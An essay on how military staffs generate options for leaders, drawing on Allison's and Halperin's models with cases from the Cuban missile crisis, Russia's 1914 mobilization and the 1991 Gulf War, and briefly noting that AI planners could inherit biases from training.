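# Where military options come from: routines, service interests and AI planners

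## What a military option is and why one may be missing

Heads of government who consider using force usually choose among options that a military staff has written, so the staff's list limits their decision. From the late 1960s, two American scholars of government, Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, argued that such lists depend more on existing plans, routines and the interests of the armed services than on a search for what would best serve the leader's aim. Their argument has a new application now that AI systems can draft options for commanders. An AI planner has no budget or career to protect, but its training may still bias the options it writes.

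Allison developed his side of the argument by studying the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on the 28th. Kennedy took advice from a group soon named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. Its members included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, CIA director John McCone, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services). Taylor was the only serving officer in the group.

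In August 1962, according to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011), Kennedy called for a study of ways to remove any nuclear missile installations from Cuba, including a "pinpoint" attack. From the first day of the crisis, he kept returning to an air attack on the missile sites alone, often called a "surgical" strike at the time. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript from the historians Naftali and Zelikow, records him saying that evening that he did not want to "abandon just knocking out these missile bases". He thought a narrow strike would be easier to justify politically than a general one and less likely to grow into a wider war. Taylor answered that the Chiefs would rather take no military action than so limited a strike. Three days later the Chiefs argued for a surprise attack on a comprehensive set of targets. On 21 October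 General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, outlined an attack on the missile sites and the defences around them, but strongly recommended adding the Cuban airfields and bombers. Kennedy agreed that a strike should probably include the aircraft. These exchanges raise the question of why his military advisers kept proposing a larger attack than he wanted.

### From an idea to an option

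A military option is an action specified well enough that a leader could order it, with the forces, targets, timing and expected result already settled. Until then, "air strike", or even "air strike on the missiles", is only an idea. McNamara drew this distinction on the evening of 16 October, when he told Kennedy that no specific plan limited to the missiles and the nuclear storage sites existed yet and that "we ought to provide you that option". He added that it would be an easy job.

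The same transcript shows what the job involved. Reconnaissance aircraft would photograph the island on Wednesday. Technicians would process the film on Thursday, and analysts would interpret it that night. On Friday planners would turn the results into target folders, which pilots use to find and hit their targets, and the attack could take place on Saturday. Taylor estimated that about 400 pilots would need briefing, which would take at least 24 hours after the new intelligence arrived. Folders already existed for the known targets in Cuba, but not for the missile launchers, which the Americans had only just discovered. In that one respect, preparations were further along for the older targets, which only a wider strike would hit, than for the strike Kennedy had in mind.

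Sweeney's plan of 21 October had all the parts of a military option. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records that he assigned aircraft to each launcher, each nearby anti-aircraft missile site and each airfield, and totalled the sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Taylor supplied the expected result, which was to destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy then set the timing as Monday morning or any time later that week.

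The people who write military options rarely sit with the president. In 1962 the work fell to Atlantic Command, the headquarters responsible for operations around Cuba, to Sweeney's air planners, and to the Joint Staff, the officers who serve the Joint Chiefs. They started from contingency plans, which staffs write in advance for situations that may arise. Atlantic Command had three for Cuba. Operation Plan 312 was for an air attack, Plan 314 for a deliberate invasion after 18 days of preparation, and Plan 316 for a quicker invasion. Plan 312 gave first priority to aircraft, anti-aircraft and radar installations, and airfields. Planners had used such plans before. In April 1961, just after the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, McNamara asked about Cuba, and the Chiefs replied with an outline for overthrowing Fidel Castro's government. They based it on an earlier version of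 Plan 312, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1961).

*Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) describes a modern American system in which planners at the regional combatant commands do most of the writing of options. The Joint Staff often passes White House requests on to them, and civilian review in the Pentagon can add weeks or months. The paper also finds that civilians want several possibilities quickly, as material for a discussion, while officers learn to wait for a clear goal, develop a detailed plan and deliver it as their best military advice. But a president often cannot settle on a goal before knowing what each course would require and risk, so each side waits for the other, and the president may get a short list of options even though no one meant to shorten it.

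### Open search and Allison's three models

To say that an option is missing from a list, we need some idea of what a full list would contain. We can get one by imagining an open search, which looks for any feasible action that would serve the goal, without starting from existing plans. A staff searching this way in October 1962 would have started with the aim of getting the missiles out of Cuba, asked what could achieve it, and only then considered which forces could do it. Kennedy came close to this when he told his advisers, as Allison quotes him, to survey "all possible courses of action". They considered six kinds: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, blockade, air strike and invasion. No real staff can search without limit, because time is short and each idea takes work before anyone can judge it. Open search is therefore a standard for comparison, and the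 dispute is over how far real staffs fall short of it and why.

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, set out three ways of explaining what a government does, and introduced them with a chess analogy. An observer who could see the moves on a screen, but not who was making them, would naturally assume a single player with a plan for winning. In Model I, the rational-actor model, the analyst likewise treats the government as one agent with one set of goals, one set of alternatives and one estimate of what would follow from each, and assumes that it picks the alternative whose consequences rank highest. The analyst then infers the goal from the act, reasoning that the nation must have had some goal for which the act was the best means. If an alternative's expected consequences get worse, or its chance of success falls, the nation becomes less likely to choose it.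 On this view, an option that nobody offers was either impossible or plainly worse than the others.

In Allison's Model II, the organizational-process account, options are outputs of routines and plans that existed before the problem arose. Suppose a chess observer sees the king's rook, the bishop and their pawns make the same attack in several games, whatever the opponent does. The observer might suspect that the player is a loose alliance of semi-independent organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Allison compared the leader to a quarterback, who can call any play the team has practised but cannot have eleven men improvise a new one. The best forecast of what an organization will do tomorrow is therefore what it is doing today. In Allison's telling, Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilization or none at the outbreak of the First World War, because the Russian military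 organization could not carry out a partial one.

Or suppose the black rook makes a move that loses its side a knight for no gain, but makes the rook the chief guardian of the "palace" on that part of the board. The observer might now suspect that several players share control of the pieces, want different things and bargain over each move. This is Model III, the bureaucratic-politics account, which Allison went on to develop with Halperin. Officials in different posts see different sides of an issue and fight for what they believe is right, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen alone. Allison held that officials inside the departments, well below the president, frame most problems and specify most of the alternatives, and that their incentives push them to become advocates. An option may therefore be missing from the list because nobody fought for it or because somebody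 with influence fought against it.

Allison thought Model I needed supplementing, and perhaps replacing in places, but he did not ask readers to discard it. He presented his claims about organizations as tendencies that hold "more or less", which makes them harder to refute or confirm with a single case.

### Four reasons for a missing option

Suppose guns on a cliff above a strait are firing on merchant ships. The president of a nearby country wants to silence them with as few deaths as possible and asks her staff for options. They propose either bombing every gun position along the coast or sending warships to escort the merchant ships. They don't offer the option she had vaguely pictured, a night raid to wreck the guns.

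The raid may be impossible because the cliff is beyond the range of any helicopter the country owns and no boat can land beneath it.

A raid may also be missing from the president's options because nobody has planned or rehearsed the landing, even though the helicopters could get there. Preparing it would take a survey of the cliff and six weeks of training, and she wants her answer by Friday. The staff already has a bombing plan, which it updates every spring, and the navy practises escort duty each month. The planners have nothing against a raid, but they send up the options they have ready.

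In a third version, the marines rehearsed exactly this landing last autumn, but the officer who could write it up is an airman and prefers not to. Parliament votes on new bombers in two months, and a successful raid would give the marines both the credit and the mission. So he never drafts the page on the raid, though he tells no lies about it.

Finally, the planners may have considered the raid and sincerely judged it unwise. In this case, they drafted the plan in full and tested it in a war game, where the garrison trapped the raiding party ashore in most runs. They concluded that the raid would kill more people than it saved and dropped it, and they would have done so whichever service supplied the men.

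The president receives the same two-item list no matter why the raid is missing. A Model I analyst would expect it to be missing because it was impossible or unwise. The organizational-process account fits a raid left out because no one had rehearsed it, and the bureaucratic-politics account fits one left out because the airman kept silent. A missing option alone therefore doesn't prove either of these last two accounts, though it is tempting to read it as proof of whichever account one already believes.

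Telling the cases apart takes evidence about how the list was written, such as drafts, minutes and the planners' recollections. It also helps to see what happens when the leader insists on a missing option. If planners produce a workable raid overnight, it was already feasible but nobody had written it down, either from reluctance or because nobody had asked. If they need six weeks, the lack of a rehearsed plan was probably the obstacle. Reluctance and sincere judgement are the hardest to separate because the same person can have both. An airman with twenty years in bombers may sincerely believe that bombing works best, even though that belief also suits his service. A better test is whether his judgement holds when it goes against his service's interests.

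An option can also be missing for more than one reason, as on the first day of the missile crisis. McNamara's remark that nobody had yet worked out a plan to strike only the missiles suggests that the option was missing partly because no plan existed. But the Chiefs had already considered such a strike in principle and rejected it. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* records them agreeing to recommend doing nothing if the decision was to attack only the missiles. Taylor objected on military grounds, telling Kennedy that such a strike would invite reprisals from whatever forces it left standing.

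McNamara, a civilian, also argued for a larger strike. In the JFK Library transcript of that morning's White House meeting, he told Kennedy that any air strike must also hit the airfields, the aircraft and the possible nuclear storage sites. He said Castro's aircraft could come in low over the water and hit the American coast, with or without nuclear weapons. This looks like a sincere judgement from someone outside the services, so it is some evidence against explaining the larger strike by service interest alone. That evidence is weakened because the Chiefs had met earlier that morning and, by Taylor's account, McNamara had heard their recommendation before he gave his own.

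## Options drawn from existing routines and plans

The organizational-process account starts from the limits of the individual mind. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of administration, argued that people try to act sensibly but cannot list every alternative, collect every relevant fact or work out every consequence. He called this bounded rationality. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes his view that an isolated individual cannot "reach any high degree of rationality". People with such limits consider a few alternatives and settle for one that is good enough.

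Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their differences. The firm copes by dealing with one goal at a time, avoiding forecasts where it can, and looking for new courses of action only when something has gone wrong. Allison used most of this in his Model II and credited them for it. He admitted that hardly anyone had yet studied government departments in this way. The model therefore came to foreign policy as a promising idea from business research, with little direct evidence about military staffs to support it.

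### From a request to a list of options

If a president wants coastal guns silenced, then on Allison's account her request passes through several stages before she receives a list of options, and some possibilities drop out along the way without anyone deciding against them.

Governments divide large problems among departments and give each the power to handle its part. Each part gets closer attention than the leader could give it, but she loses much of her say over what the departments focus on and how they prepare. The air staff treats her request as a question about targets, while the navy treats it as a question about protecting ships. Nobody is responsible for considering every possible way to stop the shelling.

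Within each department, people work by routines. A squadron fuels, arms and briefs in the same way before every mission. The rules have to be simple so that hundreds of people can learn them quickly and apply them in the same way. Allison acknowledged that where the routines suit the work, average performance over all cases is better than if the same people, with the same time and resources, approached each case afresh. The drawback is that people following routines do worse in unusual cases.

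Allison called a combination of rehearsed routines a program, in both the theatrical and computing senses of the word. A program produces a complete action, such as fighting an enemy unit or building a base, and an organization's repertoire is the set of programs it can run at a given time. He held that a repertoire is always small and that nobody can change a program much in the middle of a situation. He also thought programs matter more as an action becomes more complex and involves more people. The president's staff has programs for bombing and escort duty, but none that combines helicopters, marines and explosives in a raid.

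An organization builds programs for the situations it expects to face. Allison thought that organizations avoid estimating how likely various futures are. They stabilize what they can through agreed budget shares, alliances and tacit rules with opponents. For everything else, they prepare for standard scenarios and devise internal scores to measure how well prepared they are. His example was the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, which designed planes and trained pilots for its standard scenario of combat with enemy aircraft. Supporting ground troops in Vietnam was the more probable task, but this did little to change the scenario.

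A service's internal scoring can also affect how its planners describe an option's expected result. Suppose that the president's air force scores plans in exercises by the share of gun positions destroyed. A plan to bomb them all gets full marks, while a plan to destroy only the one battery that can reach the shipping lane scores poorly, even if it would save more lives. Planners trained under that scoring will tend to write "95 per cent of guns destroyed" as the expected result, although the president asked for fewer deaths.

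Planners search only when no program seems to fit, and Allison described the search as "simple-minded". They look first near the symptom and then near the current alternative. Here the symptom is merchant ships under fire, so they consider escorts, a different route or passage at night. The current alternative is the bombing plan, so they consider using fewer aircraft, bombing at dawn or bombing only the northern guns. They stop when something looks acceptable. Neither a landing party nor an offer to the government that owns the guns is near either starting point. The options they send up already include forces, targets, timing and expected results, because these details came with the programs.

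Allison used US Army intelligence as an example of an organization that answered a new request by doing more of what it already did. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch to evaluate intelligence. The intelligence staff grew, but most of the new people went into existing espionage work, and at the end of 1941 the staff was still concerned almost entirely with countering subversion. Similarly, the Navy at Pearl Harbor did on 7 December 1941 what it had done on the 6th, despite a war warning more than a week earlier. Anyone reasoning from the warnings would have expected the fleet to be out of harbour, with air patrols over the island and a staffed warning centre.

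Both examples come from a famous failure. Few people investigate a routine that suited the situation, so cases like these can show that routines sometimes determine the options a staff produces, but not how often.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Allison stated his conclusion in a strong and a weaker form. In the strong form, an organization's existing equipment, people and routines "exhaust the range of buttons which leaders can push". He argued that China could consider entering the Korean War in 1950 only because it already had trained, equipped soldiers it could move to North Korea. In the weaker form, existing programs only make some outcomes more likely. Leaders can make small changes to an organization's output and have some choice in how they combine the outputs of several organizations.

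The two claims differ when a leader asks for something that is not on the list. If the strong claim is right, she cannot have it until the organization builds a new program, which may take longer than the crisis lasts. If only the weaker claim holds, she can have it, but it will probably arrive late, take extra effort and resemble something the staff already does. The Korean example does not settle which claim is right. It shows that China needed an army, which a rational-actor analyst would accept, but it is little evidence of how many different things an army can do.

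### Russia's choice in July 1914

A better test is Allison's remark that the Tsar's only options in 1914 were full mobilization or none. Mobilizing meant calling up reservists and taking them to the frontier by rail on a prearranged schedule. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, a month after the assassination of the heir to its throne. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to pressure Austria without provoking its ally Germany, and mobilizing against Austria alone seemed a way to do so.

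The political scientist Jack Levy examined the case in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986) and again in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's later book on historical explanation. The chapter explains that a partial mobilization would have disrupted the railways and delayed an orderly general mobilization against Germany by months, leaving Russia exposed to a German attack and unable to come to France's aid at once. Levy quotes the historian Luigi Albertini's conclusion that the choice was "either general mobilization or none at all", which is almost exactly Allison's menu.

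Yet Nicholas did order a partial mobilization. Menning (2019), in *The Legacy of Agent No. 25*, reconstructs the events partly from Russian archives. On the evening of 28 July the chief of the General Staff issued a warning order that named 30 July as the first day of general mobilization. The Tsar approved general mobilization, then withdrew his approval in favour of a partial one, although the army had no formal plan for it. On the afternoon of the 30th he ordered general mobilization after all. Allison was wrong if he meant that the Tsar could not choose a partial mobilization, but right that the army had not prepared one. The partial mobilization order lasted about a day, which was too short to show whether the railways could have coped.

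The Tsar also had options between doing nothing and full mobilization. Menning describes an earlier crisis, in late 1912, when Austria-Hungary secretly reinforced its troops in Galicia, on the Russian border, by 75,000 to 85,000 men. Nicholas kept Russia's senior class of conscripts in uniform past the end of their service, which gave each of four frontier corps about 10,000 extra men. He moved some cavalry forward and otherwise waited, and the crisis passed.

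After the 1912 crisis, the Russians created a formal stage short of mobilization, the Period Preparatory to War. Officers returned from leave and troops guarded the railway bridges, but there was no mass call-up of reservists. Russia began this stage on 26 July 1914. It still had no workable scheme for mobilizing against Austria alone, which Menning ranks first among the deficiencies left over from 1912. That the army added a routine after a crisis but left such a serious gap fits Allison's view that organizations learn slowly and mostly from trouble. It doesn't fit the idea that the army had only two options.

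Advance planning can also produce more than all-or-nothing choices. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes a Russian mobilization schedule of 1890 with two variants, one for a main German attack on Russia. By Levy's account, Austria-Hungary's 1914 plan assigned 30 divisions to the Russian front and 10 to the Balkans, and kept 12 more that could go to either. This flexibility did not last long. Conrad, the Austrian chief of staff, said he had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would intervene, because troops sent south could not easily turn back.

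Railways cannot explain every option that Russia's leaders missed. Levy argues that they could have delayed even a partial mobilization for several more days without harming Russia's interests, because Austria could not invade Serbia before 12 August, and the more troops it committed there, the weaker it would be against Russia. The Russians didn't see this. Sazonov did not even realize that a partial mobilization would obstruct a general one. The chief of the General Staff, who had held his post for only five months and was unfamiliar with the details, failed to warn him. Russia's leaders did not need a rehearsed program in order to wait, so a shortage of programs cannot explain why they overlooked that option.

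They also had a reason for full mobilization that was unrelated to timetables. Russian intelligence officers believed, partly from a spy's reports, that Austria needed at most seven corps to subdue Serbia. Menning writes that on 28 July they counted 13 corps mobilizing, more than three-quarters of the Austro-Hungarian army, and suspected that something larger was coming. A Model I analyst would consider that a good reason for full mobilization.

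Germany nearly tested the strong claim directly. Its war plan sent the army through Belgium to attack France first. When the diplomat Gottlieb von Jagow asked in 1912 for the march through Belgium to be reconsidered, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, refused. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser received a report that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone, and he announced that the whole army would march east instead. Moltke objected and the Kaiser overruled him, but the report turned out to be mistaken, so the army never had to attempt the change.

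Levy concludes that the plans narrowed leaders' choices at several points, but that it would be "spurious" to call them the primary cause of the war. Drawing on his 1986 article, he traces the plans to alliances, a belief in the advantages of attacking, and compromises between soldiers and politicians. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, is blunter and calls the military-timetable explanation "specious". He points out that generals in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg pressed for mobilization but did not get it until the politicians had decided on war.

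Herwig's point is about who chose war, not which options they had, which is the subject of Allison's menu. Politicians can make the final decision and still choose from a list that a general staff wrote years before. On the narrower question of which options were available, 1914 supports the weaker claim. The lack of a plan made partial mobilization difficult and fragile, but the Tsar still ordered it.

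### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

The American political scientists Bendor and Hammond criticized the logic of Model II, focusing on the fuller version in Allison's 1971 book. Allison had reasoned that because people of limited ability follow simple rules, their organizations behave simply, so what an organization does today is the best forecast of what it will do tomorrow. Bendor and Hammond accept that people follow simple rules but deny that this makes an organization's behaviour simple.

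Their most striking example is a rule in which each decision depends only on the one before it:

x′ = 3.7x(1 − x)

Suppose x′ = 3.7x(1 − x), where x is a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of a staff's time that goes to one task, and x′ is its value in the next period. If x starts at 0.4, the next value is 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.888. Applying the rule repeatedly then gives 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826 and 0.532. Anyone who saw only these numbers would probably think they were random, but chance plays no part. Small errors also grow. Starting at 0.41 instead of 0.4 makes the tenth new value 0.831 instead of 0.532. But if we replace 3.7 with 2, the sequence goes from 0.4 to 0.48 to 0.4992 and settles at 0.5. Knowing that an organization follows a simple rule is therefore not enough to tell us whether its behavior will stay the same from one period to the next.

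Bendor and Hammond use this formula only to show that Allison's inference fails logically, and do not suggest that any real agency follows it. But the formula also supports his case about missing options. Starting from 0.4, its values stay between 0.256 and 0.925 however long it runs. Behaviour can therefore be very hard to predict and still never enter large parts of the possible range. In the same way, a staff's proposals could surprise its president every time without ever including a raid.

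In a second example, an official learns by trying two methods, one of which works 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. After each success he becomes more inclined to repeat the method, and after each failure less so. A perfect calculator would eventually use the better method every time. If success and failure shift the official's inclination at the same rate, he will in the long run use the better method in a proportion of cases equal to (1 − 0.6)/[(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.6)], or two-thirds. His behaviour is therefore more varied than the best strategy would produce, because he still uses the weaker method a third of the time.

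The objection most relevant to military options is that a few routines can be combined into many plans. Allison liked to compare government to chess, and Bendor and Hammond think the comparison works against him. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet nobody will ever exhaust the positions these moves can produce. A navy has more kinds of ship than chess has pieces, and each ship has more procedures than a piece has moves. Even a force with only eight procedures has 6,720 possible plans that use five different procedures in some order (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4).

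This is a serious problem for the strong claim, since leaders who can combine programs have far more choices than there are programs. But most of those 6,720 plans will never reach a president. Someone has to think of a combination, check that its parts fit together and work out the details, and a staff that searches near its current plan will consider only a few. A legal chess move takes no resources to carry out. Russia's partial mobilization would have combined corps, reservists and trains that the army already had, but it would have interfered with another combination the army might need days later.

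Bendor and Hammond add that rules can generate new rules. If a defence ministry spends a tenth of its budget on research every year, that rule produces new weapons, and each weapon brings its own procedures. It is also hard to predict decisions from a large collection of rules. A judge may follow legal precedent faithfully, and a lawyer may still be unable to predict which precedent the judge will choose. The same problem arises when a staff has several contingency plans. It is easy to show afterwards that an option came from an existing plan, but Model II is useful only if an analyst could have predicted which plan the staff would use.

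### Teams, specialists and the standard of comparison

Bendor and Hammond's other main objection is that an organization need not share the limits of its members. One person attends to one thing at a time, but an organization can have many people work on parts of a problem at once, provided that somebody finds a sensible way to divide it. Specialists also make fewer errors in their own field than laymen, and an idea that is new to one profession may be routine in another. When environmental analysts joined the US Army Corps of Engineers, they asked questions about water projects that seemed alien to the engineers but were standard in their own profession.

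An organization can also set several teams to work on the same problem. The US Navy did this with a key component of its Polaris missile, to improve the odds of having it ready on time. If n teams work independently, and each succeeds with probability p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three independent teams each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The organization will therefore probably succeed even though each team will probably fail. A fourth team would raise the figure to about 0.76. If success means finding a workable option outside the existing plans, a leader can improve her chances a good deal by asking more than one group.

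The result depends heavily on the assumption that teams find the option independently, but planning teams in one military often share the same training, manuals and contingency plans. Suppose that in half of all cases this common background leads every team to overlook the option, and that in the other half each team finds it independently with probability 0.6. Each team still has a 0.3 chance overall, but the chance that at least one of three finds it is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468, and adding teams cannot raise it above 0.5. Bendor and Hammond's formula is therefore a reason to want planners with different backgrounds, as well as more of them. It is also consistent with Allison's worry that a common repertoire can lead a whole staff to miss the same option.

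Bendor and Hammond trace much of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. Allison's book begins with Model I, which assumes a perfect reasoner, and any real department looks slow and clumsy by comparison. Simon began with an unaided person of ordinary ability. Routines look like an achievement from that starting point, because habit frees attention for whatever is new in a situation. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have photographed the missile sites or run a blockade in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), by Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, reflects this more favourable view, describing routines as where organizations store their capabilities.

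They suggest comparing Model II with a single decision-maker of limited ability, to separate the effects of organization from the effects of human limits. In this comparison, an organization can both keep people from thinking of an option and supply the knowledge needed to develop it. A president working alone might think of the night raid in a minute, because she isn't limited to a repertoire of routines. But she could not turn the idea into an option without people who know the tides, the helicopters and the garrison.

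### What remains of the account

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow moved somewhat closer to Simon's view in the revised edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), the book that grew out of the 1968 paper. They renamed Model II "Organizational Behavior" and gave more weight to the purpose of procedures. Munson (2013), in *The Fog of Organizations*, quotes their argument that organizing exists so that any trained person can do a normal task on any day. An airline has failed if passengers need to know the pilot's name to judge whether a flight is safe. In such a setting, "successful compliance is successful performance", and people ask what someone in their role ought to do in this kind of situation.

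This at least partly answers the complaint about baselines, but the revised book still warns leaders, much as the 1968 paper did, that organizations are blunt instruments and rarely carry out unfamiliar tasks as designed. It adds a warning missing from the 1968 list, that when several organizations' programs come together, their routines may interact with unforeseen and possibly dangerous results. Bendor and Hammond had used combinations of routines to show how much an organization can do, but such combinations can also lead it to do things nobody chose.

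The weaker claim, that a staff under pressure begins with the plans it has, still holds up reasonably well. The less time the staff gets, the more its options will resemble those plans. Munson, a retired Marine officer, sees this in the planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners worked from an existing, partly formed plan, and the military had organizations that were very good at the combat phases but none responsible for working out what came afterwards. His account is a practitioner's reading, not a study of the drafts, so it cannot rule out other reasons for the gap in postwar planning.

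Businesses also tend to consider few options. Munson cites Paul Nutt's study of 168 business decisions, in which only 29 per cent of the organizations considered more than one alternative. This is good evidence that wide searches are rare, but it does not show whether routine, haste or somebody's preference kept them narrow.

Allison himself attributed short lists mainly to each organization's interest in controlling choices, rather than to routine. In a 1971 passage that Bendor and Hammond quote, he called this interest "more important" than the effort of working out alternatives. An organization might exert control by "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes". Bendor and Hammond object that this brings conflicting goals into a model that does not need them. Habit alone could produce the president's two-item list, even if everyone on her staff shared her goals exactly. Habit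 is a much weaker explanation for a staff offering one serious option between two that it expects her to reject.

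## Options shaped by service interests and bargaining

Planners who offer the president one serious option between two they expect her to reject are trying to make the choice for her. In Allison's Model III, the bureaucratic-politics account, a government's action is the outcome of overlapping bargaining games among officials who want different things. The analyst explains the action by working out who took part, what each wanted, how much power each had and how they manoeuvred.

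Allison thought that an official's post strongly influences what he wants, and repeated the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Hoyt, 2000) lists national security, domestic politics and personal interests among the other influences Allison allowed for. An official's power comes partly from rank and from having information and resources that others need. It also depends on what Allison called action-channels, the established procedures that determine who takes part in a decision and how much influence they have. An option can drop out without anyone opposing it. Bendor and Hammond quote Allison's remark that some choices "are not made because they are not recognized or are raised too late".

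Halperin had seen such bargaining firsthand. According to Time's *The Rules of the Game*, he was a middle-ranking Pentagon official under McNamara and played a key role in preparing the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret study of the Vietnam War. Allison and Halperin (1972) set out their joint version of the account in *Bureaucratic Politics*, and Halperin expanded it in a book two years later. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter (2006) revised that book and added three decades of new cases in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. They argue that a decision that looks like a planned attempt to influence another country may be a shaky compromise between rivals at home.

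### What the services want

*Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) quotes Allison and Halperin's list of what organizations seek: autonomy, morale, the organization's essence, its roles and missions, and its budget. Each can affect what a service's officers propose.

Organizational essence is Halperin's term for the dominant group's view of what missions and capabilities an organization should have and what kinds of people should belong to it. In the US Air Force, the dominant group preferred fast combat aircraft to the A-10, a slow plane built to support ground troops. The Air Force planned to retire much of its A-10 fleet before the 1991 Gulf War. Two Army generals, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander in the Gulf, increased the number sent to the war. The 150 that went destroyed about 1,000 tanks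 and 1,200 artillery pieces, around a quarter of Iraq's arsenal. If the Air Force had already retired them, nobody could have offered an option that relied on them. Because essence influences what a service buys and rehearses, it can limit the list of military options years before a crisis.

A service's missions are the jobs it is responsible for. Officers who want to protect a mission have a reason to propose operations that involve it. Halperin thought rivalry over missions could grow in a crisis, when people are paying attention and decisions set precedents. He cited the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA and the armed services both worried about how intelligence operations would affect their future responsibilities.

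Autonomy means control over one's own forces. During the planning for the Gulf War, Marine officers feared that Schwarzkopf's mostly Army planners would treat their force like an Army corps and use its aircraft to support Army units. Officers with this worry will prefer operations that their service can run alone. That works against plans like the night raid on the coastal guns, in which marines would depend on another service's helicopters. Morale matters too. The Marine commander in the Gulf, General Walter Boomer, recalled that being assigned a supporting attack "just drove some Marines crazy", because they wanted to be in the main one.

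Budget is the most familiar of these interests, but the evidence for it is weaker. A planner might favour an option that shows off a weapon whose funding is in doubt, but services sometimes turn money down. In the year before the Gulf crisis, the Pentagon resisted congressional efforts to buy four more transport ships, and shifted the $600 million Congress had approved to other programs or left it unspent. When the crisis came, only about a third of the reserve transport fleet deployed on schedule. Monten and Bennett also cite a study of 25 cases in which organizations stood to gain or lose an important unit. In ten, the organization rejected the addition or accepted the loss.

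Monten and Bennett conclude that organizational culture, their term for officers' shared ideas about their proper work, explains more than the pursuit of bigger budgets does. This is close to what Halperin meant by essence, so their evidence supports that part of his account but counts against the part about money.

### Interest and sincere belief

Officials can serve an organizational interest without being cynical. An airman with twenty years in bombers may honestly believe that what is good for his service is good for the country. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) describes officials as pursuing organizational, personal and political interests along with "their own beliefs about what is right".

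General Michael Dugan, the Air Force chief of staff in 1990, probably believed sincerely in air power. He told reporters that September that it was the country's only way to avoid heavy casualties in the Gulf. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney fired him the day after the interview appeared. Monten and Bennett point out that Dugan's remarks did not seem designed to help his career or to promote any particular weapon.

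Some officials mislead the president. Gelb and Halperin describe how CIA director Allen Dulles and his assistant Richard Bissell won approval for the Bay of Pigs landing. They stressed its secrecy, which persuaded Kennedy to exclude most of the experts at the State Department and the CIA. When he worried about a complete failure, they assured him that the exiles could escape to nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But fewer than a third of the exiles had any guerrilla training, an almost impassable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains, and nobody had told the leaders to go there if the landing failed.

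### How an interest changes the list

The simplest way to shape a list of options is to leave some out. In 1968, a group led by Halperin drafted an American proposal for arms talks with the Soviet Union. Rosati (1981), in *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework*, reports the writer John Newhouse's belief that the Joint Chiefs supported the proposal on condition that it exclude both a ban on missiles with several independently targeted warheads and a limit on missile defences. If Newhouse was right, Halperin's own group left out two options to get the Chiefs' agreement.

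The option of an early offensive against Iraq lost its advocate in a similar way in the autumn of 1990. General Merrill McPeak, Dugan's successor, told Powell that if there was going to be an offensive, an early one would suit the Air Force best because the Iraqis were digging in. Powell replied that the other services, especially the Army, needed more time. Both men had sound military reasons for views that also suited their services. The other chiefs agreed with Powell, and McPeak did not take his argument to Cheney or the president.

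Officials may also drop an option because they think the public would not accept it. Gelb and Halperin argue that presidents and their staffs avoid discussing domestic politics when war is at stake, since it looks improper. Officials who do not know the president's political views then rely on their own guesses and drop some options before he can say whether he would have defended them.

Planners can also present an option but say it needs such a large force that the leader loses interest. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser in 1990, recalled that the White House was used to the military "coming in with very large force requirements for contingency plans". He attributed this partly to caution, but he also thought that officers sometimes wanted to dissuade the president from acting. The two motives are hard to separate because asking for too few troops may lead to deaths, while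 asking for too many mostly wastes time and money. Checking whether the same officers ask for less when they favour an operation could help to distinguish them.

A service may also want an option to include more targets. During the 1991 air campaign, Air Force planners gave priority to targets inside Iraq, particularly in Baghdad. Army staff wanted more attacks on the Iraqi troops their soldiers would soon face, and they set up daily procedures to keep those strikes from being diverted. General Buster Glosson, who ran the air offensive, believed that bombing Baghdad did at least as much to defeat the Iraqi army as attacking its divisions directly. This dispute was about dividing attacks in a war already under way, so it is only indirect evidence about how officers write options. But the easiest way to settle such a dispute is to hit both sets of targets, so a small attack could grow considerably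 if several services had to agree to it.

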